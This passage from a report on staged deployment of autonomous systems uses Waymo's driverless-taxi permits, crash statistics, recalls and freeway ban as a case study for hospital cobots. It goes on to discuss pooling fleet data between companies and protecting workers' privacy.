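Driverless taxis are the best-documented example of staged expansion. In California, a company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Few companies have reached the later stages. A California State Assembly document lists 36 with permits to test with a driver, six that have received permits to test without one,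 and three that have received permits to deploy driverless cars. One company, Cruise, lost both of its driverless permits.

The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. Even 50,000 miles without a serious-injury crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than 60 per million miles. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in its cities at 0.21 per million miles, and showing a rate no higher than that with the same confidence would take about 14 million miles without such a crash. The regulator therefore has to rely on other evidence and keep monitoring safety after deployment.

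By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The first figure is based on only about three crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be as small as about 85%. Waymo calculated these figures itself, and the human figures leave out freeways.

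Independent researchers also found a lower crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. But the institute's president warned that the federal data are not good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

This record did not prevent Waymo's cars from failing repeatedly in freeway construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describe the company's first attempts to keep its cars out of these zones. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from Vietnam, gives the later counts from Waymo's recall documents.

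| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo's driverless taxis begin using California freeways |
| April–May 2026 | Cars enter closed construction zones more than a dozen times, and Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 cars for a software update |
| July 2026 | Freeway rides resume |
| 1 October–6 November 2026 | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes, and Waymo tightens its operating limits |
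| 9 November 2026 | Three more cars enter a closed construction area |
| 11 November 2026 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | Waymo files another recall, covering 4,488 cars |

None of the 11 cases in the autumn led to a collision or injury, so they barely affect an injury rate. They still put road workers at risk, so a deployer needs to track near misses separately. *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), from the Spanish-language news site Infobae, reports a similar objection from Koopman that combined safety figures can give too little weight to unusual cases and minor incidents.

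California withdrew Waymo's permission only for freeways, where its robotaxis had gone wrong in construction zones, and the cars kept running on ordinary streets. The state will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed these rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, which made the withdrawal easier.

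As with construction zones, a problem with school buses returned after a fix. In 2025 the Austin school district listed 19 occasions on which Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, at least five of them after an update meant to correct this (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

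Restricting where and when the cars drive can limit harm while engineers look for a repair. When a Waymo car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company tightened its weather and map restrictions the same day and began a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. These steps did not fully solve the problem. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

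Expansion also makes rare events more frequent. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, although the crash rate per million miles was falling. A supplier that expands from one hospital to 50 should likewise expect more serious errors in total, with 25 times as many even if it halves each robot's error rate.

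### Where the comparison fails

A hospital cannot simply copy this method, because workplace robots have no measure as convenient as miles driven. Picks are hard to compare, since one may involve a carton in an empty room and the next a glass ampoule beside a nurse. Most of this work also has no human benchmark, because few hospitals record how often nurses drop a pack or take the wrong size of syringe. The hospital would need to measure how often these errors happen before the robot arrives.

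Waymo owns its cars, so it can collect every record and restrict the whole fleet within a day. A robot manufacturer may have hundreds of customers with different grippers, shelves and software versions, and some customers may refuse updates or keep their robots off the network. American driverless-car companies also have to report even very minor crashes to the federal regulator, while much less information is public about workplace robots.

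Some differences favour the hospital. It can move its shelves, lock a door or stop using the robot for an afternoon, while Waymo cannot change the roads. A slow arm that stops for a nurse also carries less kinetic energy than a car on a freeway. Driverless taxis are good evidence for how to organise an expansion, but because of these differences their injury rates do not predict how safe a cobot will be.

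### Sharing fleet data between companies

In a hospital where a robot makes 500 picks a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 picks will appear about every 200 days. Fifty hospitals that pooled data from similar robots would see it about every four days, and all of them could benefit from the first repair. Pooling also gives each hospital warning of problems it has not yet seen, provided the others have similar rooms and stock.

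Companies have reasons to keep such data to themselves. A list of failures can embarrass a supplier and help its competitors, and a record of near misses may later become evidence that a company knew about a hazard. Customers may object to sharing images of their buildings or products. Even companies willing to share data may count interventions differently. If one logs every safety stop as an intervention and another logs only the stops that needed a technician, the company with the more thorough records will look worse.

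Insurers need operating data to price the risk, so they could offer lower premiums to companies that share it. This might persuade a hospital to contribute its robots' logs, but only if the insurer does not raise the premium for every near miss the hospital reports.

Companies could share records of events without sharing the images. Each record could contain the type of event, its probable cause, the robot and software version, the remedy, and the number of picks over the same period. These details would be enough to warn others and calculate event rates, but suppliers would need a separate agreement to share the additional data required to retrain a policy.

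### Workers' privacy

The robot's cameras will record nurses as well as shelves. Its log may also show who reached across the arm, who took ten minutes to answer a call and who was in the room at 3 a.m. *Occupational safety innovation*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes collecting even more data, through sensors on employees' bodies, to help predict unsafe situations. Such data might prevent injuries, but a manager could also use them to monitor how fast people work.

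In the EU, images and logs that identify a nurse are personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation applies. The hospital needs a lawful reason to collect them and may keep only what its purpose requires. It can delete images of ordinary picks within a day, blur faces before storing the rest, and replace names with job roles. For most near misses, the person's outline and distance from the arm are enough to find the cause.

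Staff should know what the robot records, who can see it and when the hospital deletes it. The hospital should also promise in writing not to use the log for discipline or performance reviews, and agree any exceptions with staff beforehand. If nurses expect blame for reporting a near miss, some will stop reporting. Rare events would then disappear from the log, the Good-Turing estimate would fall, and the hospital might give the robot more work on the basis of incomplete records.
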